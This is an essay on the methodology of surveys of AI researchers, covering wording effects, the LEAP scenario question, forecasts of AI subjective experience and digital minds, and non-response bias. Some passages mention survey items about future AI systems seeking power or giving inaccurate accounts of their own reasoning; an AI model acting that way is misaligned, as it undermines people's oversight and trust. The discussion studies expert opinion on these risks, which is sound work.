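The true figure for extinction may be well below the limit. Besides the respondents' comments, Grace says that in her experience AI researchers often express more concern about matters other than extinction. She also suspects that the word "extinction" makes people think of different causes than "disempowerment" does. Someone asked only about extinction may think of a plague or a war with machines, and not of a slow, irreversible transfer of decisions to AI systems. These causes also call for different precautions. Tighter control of DNA synthesis laboratories could help prevent a plague, but it would do little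 to keep people in charge of companies and governments.

Like Gizmodo, IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) left out disempowerment. It also called the median an "average estimate", which many readers will take to be the mean. Leaving out disempowerment also distorts comparisons with other surveys. The XPT's median of 3% among AI experts was for literal extinction by 2100, so it isn't directly comparable to ESPAI's 5%, which also covers disempowerment and has no deadline.

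AI Impacts could ask a random part of its sample about extinction alone and another part about disempowerment without extinction. If support theory is right, the two medians might add up to more than the figure for the combined outcome, but readers would know which of the two outcomes researchers consider more likely.

### A change that made no difference

Some changes of wording do not affect the answers. AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, which it defined as research aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI systems rather than improving their capabilities. In 2023 it gave half of the respondents four examples, as in earlier rounds, and the other half the same four plus a fifth about bias in AI.

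Grace and colleagues found that the extra example did not affect the results, though it might have attracted researchers who care about discrimination and have little interest in more distant dangers. They combined the two groups, and about 70% of the 1,329 respondents wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. With some 660 people in each group, the survey could easily have missed a difference of less than about five percentage points, but a large effect is unlikely. The share had been 49% in 2016 and 68% in 2022, when everybody saw only the four original examples, so the result also makes the trend over time easier to trust.

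This was a mild change, and the question was easier. Respondents chose among five answers from "much less" to "much more", and most probably had an opinion about whether their field pays enough attention to safety. Far fewer probably have one about whether the chance of a catastrophe is 5% or 0.5%. Wording probably matters least where people can answer from a view they already hold, although one null result is weak evidence for a general rule.

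### The LEAP scenarios

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute got into a dispute about what one of its questions had measured. The institute had given LEAP, its expert panel, three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would have taken an experienced person eight hours in 2025, and robots in some homes can load a dishwasher, though more slowly than most people. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. The "moderate" scenario was between these two.

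The institute then asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for the general level of AI progress. The average expert answered 23% for "rapid" and 28% for "slow". The institute's report and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) presented these figures as the chances the average expert gave each scenario.

The objections began with Yarrow Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Bouchard pointed out that the institute had dropped the words "best matching" when it reported the results, and later that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. If a forecaster expects Joe Biden to win 55% of the national vote, Biden's chance of victory might be 70% or 90%, but it is not 55%.

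In December the forum writer titotal worked through the mathematics in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't, because people disagree about what they have seen. She should then expect an average share of 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. Reading that 36% as her probability of rapid progress would overstate it by more than half.

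The best answer also depends on how the institute scores it. She should answer 36% if the penalty is the square of the error, which titotal says is the rule the institute uses. If the penalty were the size of the error, she should answer 20%, the share in the likelier of her two cases. The predicted share equals her probability only if she expects the whole panel to agree on the correct scenario and knows that the error is squared. Few respondents are likely to have worked this out while answering a survey question three and a half pages long.

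Some respondents misread the question. One superforecaster admitted thinking it asked for the chance that a scenario would win the most votes, and the report's own footnote described it in nearly the same way. The panelists may therefore have been answering at least three different questions, and nobody can now tell which one the 23% figure applies to.

By 2 December the institute had corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. The new wording describes the question accurately, but it can't fix the answers of people who misunderstood the question.

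The institute chose this unusual design because the panel's votes can be counted. Nobody could score a direct probability, since people in 2030 may well disagree about which scenario came true. Karger also argued that asking experts to forecast what the others will say is useful because it separates a stubborn person's own view from the panel's. He thought the error had little effect on the report because each of its five main findings had several pieces of evidence behind it. titotal accepted that one question out of 18 does not discredit the rest, but noted that only a handful of the 18 dealt with AI progress in general and that the announcement had cited this one twice. The proposed remedy was to ask directly for the probability of each scenario and add a separate question that the institute can score. That seems clearly better, since readers mainly want to know what the experts expect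 to happen.

Bouchard also complained that even the "slow" scenario required a lot of progress. Panelists could not choose "none of these", and there was no scenario in which AI more or less stood still. On this view, the list anchored panelists by suggesting what range was reasonable. Bouchard called the slow scenario nearly AGI, and noted that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus did not expect a reliable, general household robot until mid-2032. That comparison is weak, because the robots in the slow scenario need a consistent environment and occasional help from a person.

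One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers slower progress too, so a panelist who expected stagnation could still predict votes for "slow". Other LEAP questions allow for very low progress, and adding scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey. Some people had objected that the slow scenario had already happened. A grantmaker who had recommended funding for the institute added that if panelists had found the slow scenario too demanding, they would have given it much more than 28%.

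The last argument assumes what is in dispute. If the list of scenarios influenced people, it influenced the 28% as well. Bouchard observed that one could also have explained away a very high figure for "slow" by saying that the panelists had obviously seen past the framing. We can't tell from the answers to one version how the panel would have answered another. To find out, the institute would have to give a random half of the panel a list that includes a scenario with almost no progress and compare the results. The report's author said that LEAP was already testing the effects of framing and promised to share more of the findings.

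## Surveys about the properties of AI systems

Researchers have also run surveys about the properties of current and future AI systems, such as whether they will seek power or whether they feel anything. People disagree about what "seek power" and "feel" mean, so two respondents may be answering different questions. For some questions, nobody can tell who was right even after the date in the question has passed.

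### Traits of AI systems in 2043

In the 2023 round of ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked how likely each of eleven traits was to appear in at least some of the leading AI systems of 2043. About 650 researchers answered for each trait. They chose from five phrases, each defined by a probability range: "very unlikely" (under 10%), "unlikely" (10–40%), "even chance" (40–60%), "likely" (60–90%) or "very likely" (over 90%).

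The ranges give each answer a fixed meaning, since "likely" might otherwise mean 55% to one person and 90% to another. Respondents also don't have to invent a precise figure. But the ranges lose detail at the ends of the scale, which matters for dangerous traits. A researcher who thinks a trait has a 9% chance and one who thinks it has a one-in-a-million chance both have to choose "very unlikely".

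Grace and colleagues reported in the preprint of their paper that 82% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that some AI systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. The figure was 81% for talking like a human expert on most topics and 69% for frequently surprising people. The only trait with a median answer below "even chance" was "take actions to attain power", which is central to a prominent argument that AI could cause extinction.

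That last, seemingly reassuring result is hard to interpret. The question was about "at least some" systems, so a researcher who was sure that one leading system in a hundred would seek power should have answered "very likely". Perhaps few researchers expected even that, or perhaps many of them pictured a machine plotting a coup, while others would have counted a program that buys extra computing time to finish its work. Between 2 and 18 people per trait answered "I don't understand", and Grace and colleagues left them out. The low numbers don't show that everyone else understood the traits in the same way, because someone with a clear idea of her own about what "power" means has no reason to choose that answer.

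Whether a system has a trait can also depend on the people around it. Behaviour that surprised users in 2023 may seem ordinary to people who have lived with AI for twenty years.

ESPAI respondents also rated how likely it is that users of typical state-of-the-art AI systems in 2028 will be able to know the true reasons for a system's choice, meaning that the AI correctly explains its internal decision-making in a way people can understand. Of the 912 who answered, 61% thought this unlikely or very unlikely, and 20% gave it better than even odds. For 2043, the median answer was an "even chance" that at least some systems "can be trusted to accurately explain their actions".

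The 2028 question covered typical AI systems and the 2043 question covered at least some systems, so a researcher who expected no progress between those years could still have given a higher answer for 2043. The answers therefore don't show that researchers expect AI to become more honest about its reasoning over that period, though some probably do.

To find out who was right about explanations, people would have to compare a system's explanation of its decision with what happened inside it. That is difficult, but they could agree on what to look for, which they don't when the question is about subjective experience.

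### Subjective experience

For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and a representative sample of 825 US adults in May 2024. They invited researchers at random from the list of authors that AI Impacts had compiled for the 2023 ESPAI. The invitations said the survey was about AI but not that it was about consciousness, which made it harder for enthusiasts to self-select. Only 6.2% of the researchers who received an invitation took part.

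Dreksler and colleagues told respondents that subjective experience meant being able to "experience the world from a single point of view", and gave seeing, hearing, pleasure and pain as examples. Philosophers often say that there is "something it is like" to be a system with such experience. A machine that had visual experiences but never felt good or bad would meet the survey's definition.

Some respondents gave the probability that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by certain dates:

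| Date | Researchers: median | Researchers: mean | Public: median | Public: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already, in 2024 | 1% | 12% | 5% | 16% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 34% | 30% | 36% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 61% | 60% | 58% |

The researchers' median and mean for 2024 are far apart. At least half answered 1% or less, so for the mean to reach 12%, the other half must have averaged about 24% or more. In other words, about half practically ruled out a conscious AI, and many of the rest took the idea seriously. For 2100, the mean is lower than the median because a minority of very low answers pulls it down.

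Other respondents got the fixed-probabilities framing, which asked them to name years. The researchers' medians were 2030 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2100 for 90%. In ESPAI this framing produces earlier dates, but Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the framings here (p = .882). Their test compared the years in which each person's fitted curve reached 50%, so it could have missed a difference further along the curve. There does seem to be one, because the median researcher who gave probabilities put only a 70% chance on it happening by 2100, compared with 90% under the fixed-probabilities framing.

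This may be because respondents who named years could not choose "never". A researcher who sees a 30% chance that no AI will ever have experiences can't truthfully name a year when her probability will reach 90%, because it can't exceed 70%. If she names one anyway, she will seem more confident than she is. In ESPAI, respondents could type "never", which Grace and colleagues recorded as 100 million years.

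When asked separately for the chance that AI will never have subjective experience, the median member of the public said 25%. At least half of the public therefore could not truthfully give a year by which the chance of AI having it would reach 90%. Yet the public's median answer was 2075. That is 25 years earlier than the researchers' date, even though the researchers' median for "never" was only 10%. Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that the missing option may have made these forecasts earlier and less reliable. The 90% dates are probably best ignored.

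The median 50% date was 2050 for both groups, but this match may be a coincidence, because the groups seem to connect experience with ability in different ways. Most of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. There was no task on the list for which most researchers thought so. Someone who expects good AI therapists soon, and believes that a good therapist must have feelings, has a reason to expect conscious machines soon, but few researchers would reason this way.

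### Forecasts about digital minds

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people in more depth in February and March 2025. Caviola and Saad recruited them through research groups that study digital minds, academic networks, AI organisations and professional contacts, and approached people who had published on consciousness and AI welfare. The participants included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 experts in AI research or policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 7 professional forecasters. The other four claimed no specific expertise.

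For their questionnaire, *Forecasting Digital Minds Takeoff Scenarios* (2025), Caviola and Saad wanted people who had thought about digital minds, and they warn that the sample probably contains too many who consider them likely or important. They also introduced the subject to respondents as a "neglected issue", which may have nudged them towards taking it seriously.

The survey defined a digital mind as any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience, which includes simulated brains as well as AI systems. But participants were told to count only digital minds with at least roughly as much capacity for welfare (the capacity to be benefited or harmed) as a typical human, so a program with only faint, insect-like feeling would not count.

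The median participant in Caviola and Saad's survey gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that one will eventually be created. The median chance that one would exist by a given year rose from 4.5% for 2025 to 20% for 2030, 40% for 2040, 50% for 2050 and 65% for 2100. These estimates depend partly on views about human survival. Many participants who explained their answers mentioned a catastrophe that could come first, so a pessimist about survival would give a lower figure for 2100 than an optimist with the same theory of mind.

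The 50% chance by 2050 matches the median date from both of Dreksler and colleagues' samples, but the three groups may not have reached the same conclusion independently. Caviola and Saad's question was narrower because of its welfare threshold and broader because it included simulated brains. Participants may also have favoured 2050 because it is a round number. Their estimates weren't entirely independent of earlier work either. One participant cited an earlier ESPAI round, and another took 0.1% as a lower limit for 2030 from a paper by the philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, who had chosen that figure to be generous to sceptics and thought the real chance much higher.

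Estimates also differed widely between kinds of expert. For 2040, the median was about 50% among both the digital-minds researchers and the AI experts, 35% among the philosophers and other academics, and 15% among the forecasters. The forecasters' median is shaky because there were only seven of them. Still, the overall median of 40% depends a good deal on how many people of each kind Caviola and Saad recruited.

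### Why nobody can score the answers

Although 2024 is over, nobody can say whether the researchers who answered 1% for that year forecast better than those who answered 30%. Nor can anyone judge the forecast of a 4.5% chance of a digital mind by 2025. Waiting longer won't help unless people agree on what would show that a machine has experiences. Extinction forecasts have a different problem, because nobody would be left to check them after an extinction.

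An AI system's own statements can't settle whether it has subjective experience. Caviola and Saad's participants expected some AI systems without experience to claim they have it, and some digital minds to deny that they do. Scientists have proposed technical indicators of consciousness, but how convincing an indicator seems depends partly on which theory of consciousness one accepts, and the theories are disputed. The median researcher in Dreksler and colleagues' survey gave a 60% chance that people would be able to tell if an AI system had subjective experience.

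Some participants objected to the questions themselves. When Caviola and Saad asked whether digital minds are possible, one comment was that "possible" could mean logically possible or possible under the laws of nature. Another was that there may be no fact of the matter. Someone who believes that can't express it as a percentage, and if she writes 50%, her answer will look the same as that of someone who thinks the question has an answer but has no idea what it is.

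Organisers can instead ask participants to predict something that can be counted. Caviola and Saad asked them to guess their own group's median for 2040, and paid them partly according to how accurate their guesses were. The AI experts guessed 32% on average, but their group's median was 50%. The forecasters guessed 30%, twice their group's median of 15%. The Forecasting Research Institute used a similar method for the LEAP scenarios. These guesses can be scored, but a high score shows only that a person knows what her colleagues think, and they could all be wrong about consciousness. Seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows, have a similar problem, because there are no agreed cases of conscious and unconscious machines to test people on.

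### Whether to ask at all

Caviola and Saad argue that companies and governments need some evidence to decide how much attention digital minds deserve, and that it is better to collect it while there is still time to act. People will decide how to treat AI systems before philosophers agree, and most people don't seem to think they should wait. Dreksler and colleagues asked how confident respondents would need to be that an AI had subjective experience before giving it at least some moral consideration. The median answer was 65% among researchers and 67% among the public.

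Opinions also have consequences whether or not they are correct. If half a country believes that chatbots can suffer and the other half finds this absurd, politicians will have to deal with the disagreement, and they can learn about it early from a survey.

The main argument against such surveys is that their numbers can be mistaken for measurements. People who estimate a 20% chance of machine consciousness by 2030 never find out whether they were right, so they can't correct their methods as weather forecasters do. Knowing how to train a neural network may also be of little help in judging which theory of consciousness is true. If so, surveying ten times as many AI researchers would measure their opinions more precisely but add hardly any information about whether machines are conscious.

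This is a good reason not to use the figures as forecasts, but a weak reason not to run the surveys. Dreksler and colleagues say their forecasts are probably more useful for understanding current attitudes than for predicting technology. Caviola and Saad particularly emphasize the participants' written reasons, which readers can judge without knowing how the future turns out.

Such surveys could also include more questions whose answers can be checked later. Caviola and Saad asked what share of citizens will believe, ten years after the first digital mind is created, that digital minds should have basic protection from harm. The median answer was 50%. An opinion poll could measure this share, but people who can't agree on whether a digital mind exists won't agree on when to hold the poll. If the survey question had been about 2040 instead, a poll that year could check the answers.

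## Who is invited and who answers

Caviola and Saad's overall forecast for digital minds depended partly on how many philosophers and how many AI researchers they recruited. Everyone who surveys AI experts has a version of this problem, because nobody keeps a list of them. A survey of British doctors can start from the register of licensed doctors, but AI researchers need no licence. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) found no ready-made list to use as a sampling frame.

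The way survey organisers build their invitation list decides who counts as an expert. If they invite people who have published conference papers, a student with one paper counts as much as a famous professor. If they invite people who attended a conference, they get those who cared enough about its theme to travel. If they hand-pick leaders in the field, they may reach the best-informed people but may also favour those who share their outlook. Staff at the leading AI companies have seen systems that the public hasn't, but they chose to work there and often stand to gain from the company's success.

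### One questionnaire, four groups

Müller and Bostrom sent the same short questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013, so their results show how much the answers depend on who is invited when the wording stays the same. By high-level machine intelligence they meant a machine able to do the majority of jobs no worse than an ordinary person does them, which is less strict than ESPAI's definition.

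| Group | Invited | Replied | Median year for a 50% chance | Average probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2048 | 18% |
| Attendees of two conferences on AGI | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2040 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 (10%) | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2050 | 8% |
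| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2040 | 18% |

The four median years are within a decade of each other. The probabilities of catastrophe, which respondents gave on the assumption that such machines will exist, differ far more. The conference attendees gave an average of about 22%, while the Greek association's members and the most cited authors gave about 7%. Müller and Bostrom describe this as a difference between theoretical and technical groups, but they also say that the vast majority of the AGI attendees do technical work. Perhaps people who go to conferences about the theory or future of AI have thought more about how it could go wrong, or were worried before they went.

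Differences in response rates then gave the more worried groups more weight in the total. The AGI attendees made up 20% of the people invited and 42% of those who replied. If each group had counted in proportion to the number of people invited, the overall average would have been about 12% instead of 18%. The 12% figure is also arbitrary, because it depends on the size of each group and would change if the Greek association had 25 members instead of 250.

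Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences in the first two rows, so those attendees knew who was asking. The invitation to the most cited authors also said that Bostrom would use the answers in a forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, a title that makes his concerns fairly clear. It urged people to reply especially if they thought the exercise was futile. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for his criticism of AI, had been a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference but refused to take part, writing, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire."

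To find out whether other non-respondents shared his view, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 at random and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did. Two of these were among the most cited authors, and both expected the machines earlier than their group's median. If sceptics were staying away, one would expect later dates, but three answers are too few to show much. People who answer a second request may also differ from people who never answer.

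### Researchers inside and outside the companies

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about whether AI will take over AI research itself. Seven worked at frontier companies, which build the most advanced AI models, and four had worked at one before. Nine were academics. The others worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

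Most researchers at frontier companies saw a fairly clear path from existing systems to ones that could do AI research. Academics more often expected obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. Participants gave several explanations for the difference. Some company researchers said they had watched progress from the inside and seen earlier objections turn out to be wrong. Academics described a culture that rewards scepticism, and a PhD student said that raising such scenarios risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Participants at the companies also said that strong believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and more sceptical participants pointed out that companies have to impress investors.

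If company researchers are more confident because they have better evidence, their forecasts deserve extra weight. But if they joined because they were already confident, a survey of company staff mostly measures who applies for jobs there. The interviews can't separate these explanations, and both are probably true to some extent.

The interviews by Field and colleagues can't show how common any view is. The researchers invited 182 people and interviewed 25. They found seven by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement", eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and recommendations from earlier participants. They also looked for people with contrarian views. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but this doesn't show that 80% of AI researchers agree. The interviews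 are more useful for the reasons people gave.

### How AI Impacts recruits researchers

ESPAI's organisers try to avoid relying on contacts by writing to every author they can reach. In 2023 they wrote to people who had published the year before in NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI or JMLR. According to Grace and colleagues, 1,607 of the 20,066 emails bounced, which left 18,459 people who could have replied.

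AI Impacts first tested whether payment would raise the response rate. It offered a random 5% of the list $50 or an equivalent donation to charity, and offered another 5% nothing. The group offered payment replied at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. Half of the respondents took 16 minutes or less, which makes $50 a decent rate even for a well-paid researcher. AI Impacts also sent an announcement beforehand and at least four reminders.

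The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". Mentioning extinction might have made worried people keener to take part and led people who find the idea silly to delete the email. The emails did name some of the organisers and link to earlier ESPAI rounds, so recipients could still find out what the survey was about, but only by recognising a name or following a link.

Of the people invited, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% but would predict only about 10% for a list of more than 20,000 people. So 15% is respectable for a survey of this size. Still, 85% of the people invited didn't answer, and low response rates in other surveys don't make their opinions any easier to guess.

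### Checks for non-response bias

Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as invitees overall, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

These gaps affect the results only if the groups also hold different opinions. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the samples. Industry and academic researchers had the same median probability of an extinction-level outcome, 5%. This doesn't contradict the interviews by Field and colleagues, because industry includes many companies besides the frontier ones and the interviews were about a different question. Researchers who took their first degree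 in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, and their median probability of an extinction-level outcome was 10%, compared with 5% for those educated in Europe or North America. More replies from Asia would therefore have made the results look more alarming.

Critics worry more that people who already fear AI are the most eager to answer. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace replies that only 10.3% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. People who had thought about these effects "a little" or "very little" had a median of 5%, the same as the whole sample. Grace and colleagues found a median of 9% among those who had thought about them "a lot" or "a great deal". The median is still 5% when one leaves out the people who had thought most about these effects, so dedicated worriers can't have produced that figure.

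Removing enthusiasts from the sample, as this check does, doesn't bring back sceptics who were never in it. A researcher who has hardly thought about the subject but will spend fifteen minutes on a survey may differ from a colleague who considers the topic a waste of time. Comparing gender, region and citations doesn't solve this, because two men of the same age at the same German university can disagree about AI risk, and the sample will still look balanced if only one of them replies.

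### People who refuse

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer. He told Scientific American that "many of the questions are asked from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to questions that told respondents to assume HLMI will be built, because not every researcher accepts this assumption and almost any answer could then support an alarming conclusion. He would rather see researchers paid to analyse each risk carefully.

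He has a point about the assumption. A researcher might think there is only a 10% chance that HLMI will ever exist, and a 5% chance that it would turn out extremely badly if it did. Her overall probability of disaster from HLMI is 0.5%, and a journalist who leaves out the "if" will exaggerate it tenfold. But the survey's separate questions about extinction-level outcomes didn't assume that HLMI would exist, and their medians were 5% and 10%. The objection is a good reason to report the condition along with the number, but it doesn't fully explain the headline figure.

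Grace replied that it's important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask about this, though not only this. She also notes in the AI Impacts FAQ that half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the questionnaire mentioned extinction.

This is a reasonable defence of asking the questions, but refusals still bias the sample. Someone who refuses because the questions seem alarmist would probably have given a low probability of disaster, so each such refusal slightly raises the survey's estimate of the risk. In 2023, 492 people opened the questionnaire and left without answering anything, and we don't know why. If they all left because the questions seemed alarmist, and would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, including them would reduce the share who gave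 at least 5% from 58% to about 49%. That surely overstates the effect, because some of them must have been busy or bored, and extinction came up only on the third page.

Disapproval doesn't always keep people away. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and later regretted it, complaining that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without saying how it would happen. Other people stay away for reasons that have little to do with AI. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she generally ignores emails from strangers who want her to do more work. She suspects that the people who reply are more junior, or especially keen to be heard.

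The citation figures suggest she is right about seniority, but it's less clear that this changes the results. Of the respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents, but only 48% of those with at least twenty years in their field did. Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority makes little difference, which is true for citations but somewhat understates the difference by years of experience.

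Mitchell also criticised the list for leaving out the main conferences on AI ethics. A higher response rate wouldn't fix this, since people who aren't on the list can't reply.

### What the missing answers could change

We can calculate how much the non-respondents could matter without guessing what they think. If 15% of those invited replied, and 58% of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, then the share of everyone invited who hold that view is at least 8.7% (0.58 × 15%). It would be 93.7% if all of the other 85% agreed. The survey's answers alone can't narrow that range.

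Nobody believes that either extreme is right. A more useful calculation is how different the non-respondents would have to be to overturn a particular claim. If *x* is the share of non-respondents who would give at least 5%, then the share among everyone invited is

8.7% + 0.85*x*.

This falls below half when *x* is less than about 49%. So if non-respondents were ten percentage points less likely than respondents to put the risk at 5% or more, it would be false that most researchers do. A gap of that size is quite possible, since differences of ten points appear even among respondents, for example between the whole sample and those with twenty years' experience.

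Grace cites a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of non-respondents stay away because of their opinions, though she doubts that it is so many. In the 2024 round, two of the twelve people who used the link to explain their refusal said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. If 10% of non-respondents refused for reasons of this kind and would all have answered below 5%, while the rest resemble the respondents, then about 53% of everyone invited would have answered 5% or more. That is still a majority, but a narrow one, so "around half of AI researchers" is a safer summary than "most".

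Some conclusions don't depend on the non-respondents. More than 1,500 published researchers gave at least 5%, and even the lower bound of 8.7% is enough to show that some people in the field are worried. The results of the wording experiments also largely hold, because AI Impacts assigned the versions at random among people who had already decided to take part. Non-respondents might react to wording more or less strongly, but their absence can't have caused the differences between versions.

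The best way to narrow the range is to try much harder to get answers from a small sample of non-respondents. Grace suggests paying some researchers much more than $50 to see whether it changes the results. AI Impacts could choose several hundred non-respondents at random and offer them $500. If 60% of them answered, the gap between the lower and upper bounds would shrink from 85 percentage points to about 34, plus or minus sampling error. This would probably teach us more than inviting another 20,000 people and getting answers from 15% of them.

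### More respondents, fewer replies

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London ran a survey with more respondents than ESPAI. They took names from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before formal publication. They chose it because researchers at companies and in the public sector use it too. Papers posted in four AI-related categories between January 2020 and February 2024 gave them 165,226 authors, and in June 2024 they began inviting a random 99,516 of them. They offered no payment and sent two reminders.

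They give their response rate as 7.6%, while Grace puts it at 4%. Both figures are correct, because they count people at different stages.

| Stage | Grace and colleagues, 2023 | O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | 18,459 | 99,516 |
| Opened or started the questionnaire | 3,270 (18%) | 7,595 (8%) |
| Finished it | 2,650 (14%) | 5,318 (5%) |
| Included in the analysis | 2,778 (15%) | 4,260 (4%) |

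ESPAI did better at every stage, though its advantage is slightly smaller than it appears if the larger list included addresses that no longer worked. Having over 4,000 respondents doesn't make up for a low response rate, because a larger sample reduces only random error, which was already small in both surveys.

Grace also complains that the rival survey doesn't appear to report any effort to reduce or measure non-response bias, and that its organisers excluded 20% of the completed questionnaires. She says they chose the survey population themselves and weren't transparent about how. The criticism about transparency no longer seems fair, since O'Donovan and colleagues now describe the categories, dates and random selection. They also explain that they kept only completed questionnaires from people who had ticked a consent box. They concede that people who like answering such questions are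 unlikely to be perfectly representative, which is also true of ESPAI.

The Responsible AI UK team object to what ESPAI asks. They say the survey treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for a probability of extinction hides the diversity of researchers' views and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also note that the organisation behind ESPAI focuses on existential risk. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team wrote that the answers to their own survey were valuable for what they reveal about current perceptions of risk, not for their power to predict.

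O'Donovan and colleagues asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" instead of asking for probabilities, and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. Only 3% of the answers were about existential risk, compared with 11% about malicious use and 9% about misinformation. The 3% depends on how the categories are drawn, because "alignment and control", "disempowerment" and "advanced AI" were counted separately. Including them would bring the total to about 10% at most.

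This 3% is compatible with ESPAI's 58%. The surveys differ much more in the questions their designers chose to ask than in what researchers think. A researcher can think there is a 5% chance that AI ends in disaster and still worry most about fake videos, because she sees them every week. ESPAI respondents seem to have had similar priorities. 86% of them said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a larger share than for any other scenario on the list.

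### When the list and the question both change

Many comparisons between surveys have this problem. In 2022 Michael and colleagues surveyed people who had published at conferences on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. Grace and colleagues report that 327 people took part, out of a target population of 6,323. They also report that 36% of those who took part agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

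Language researchers may be less worried than the broader group in ESPAI, but they also answered a different question. They had to agree or disagree with a statement that set a deadline. The statement covered only catastrophes that result from AI decisions, which leaves out deliberate misuse by people. But it required less damage than ESPAI's questions about extinction, because a nuclear war need not kill everyone or permanently disempower the survivors. And a researcher who puts the risk at 5% could reasonably either agree or disagree that a catastrophe is plausible. With so many differences, we can't tell from the 36% how much of the gap between the surveys is due to who was invited.

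A 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues allows a fairer comparison. They invited 2,652 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 524 (20%) took part. Their invitation list was much like the one AI Impacts used in 2022, and respondents divided 100% probability among the same five long-run outcomes. Yet the median for the worst outcome was 2%, while the ESPAI surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023 each found 5%.

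Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people who had answered the 2016 ESPAI round, and found that newly invited researchers had similar beliefs about the progress of advanced AI. An unusual sample is therefore a less likely explanation for the lower figure. But their definition of human-level machine intelligence was less demanding, requiring machines to do almost all tasks instead of every task. Respondents may have imagined a less powerful and therefore less dangerous machine, or a different invitation may have attracted different people. To find out, somebody would have to send each version of the question to a random half of one list.

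### The November 2026 survey

More than half of the AI researchers questioned in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), published on the news site Digital Journal on 7 November 2026. The article's headline and summary omit who ran the survey, which list the researchers came from, how many replied and what the response rate was, so they aren't enough to establish which researchers the result describes. A majority would be important news if the respondents were researchers who had published at six large conferences, but it would be expected if they were people at a workshop on AI safety.

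The response rate matters just as much. If 55% of respondents held this view and 10% of the people invited had replied, anywhere from 5.5% to 95.5% of everyone invited could hold it. "Slowing or stopping" also combines two different policies, and nearly everyone in a majority for the pair could want only a modest slowdown.

In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked researchers which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Only 35% chose "somewhat slower" or "much slower", and 39% wanted faster progress. Opinion may well have shifted since then, given how much AI has advanced. But the 2023 question was about all AI progress, not just the frontier, and didn't offer stopping as an option. We therefore can't tell how large any shift was without first comparing the newer survey's list and wording with those of ESPAI.

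A petition can't show what share of a group holds a view either. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026 and signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research deliberately. The signatures show that many insiders want the option of slowing down, which is a weaker demand than slowing down now. Employees who disagreed had no way to sign against it, so the number of signatures can't be turned into a percentage of staff.

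## What happens when the same answers are combined differently

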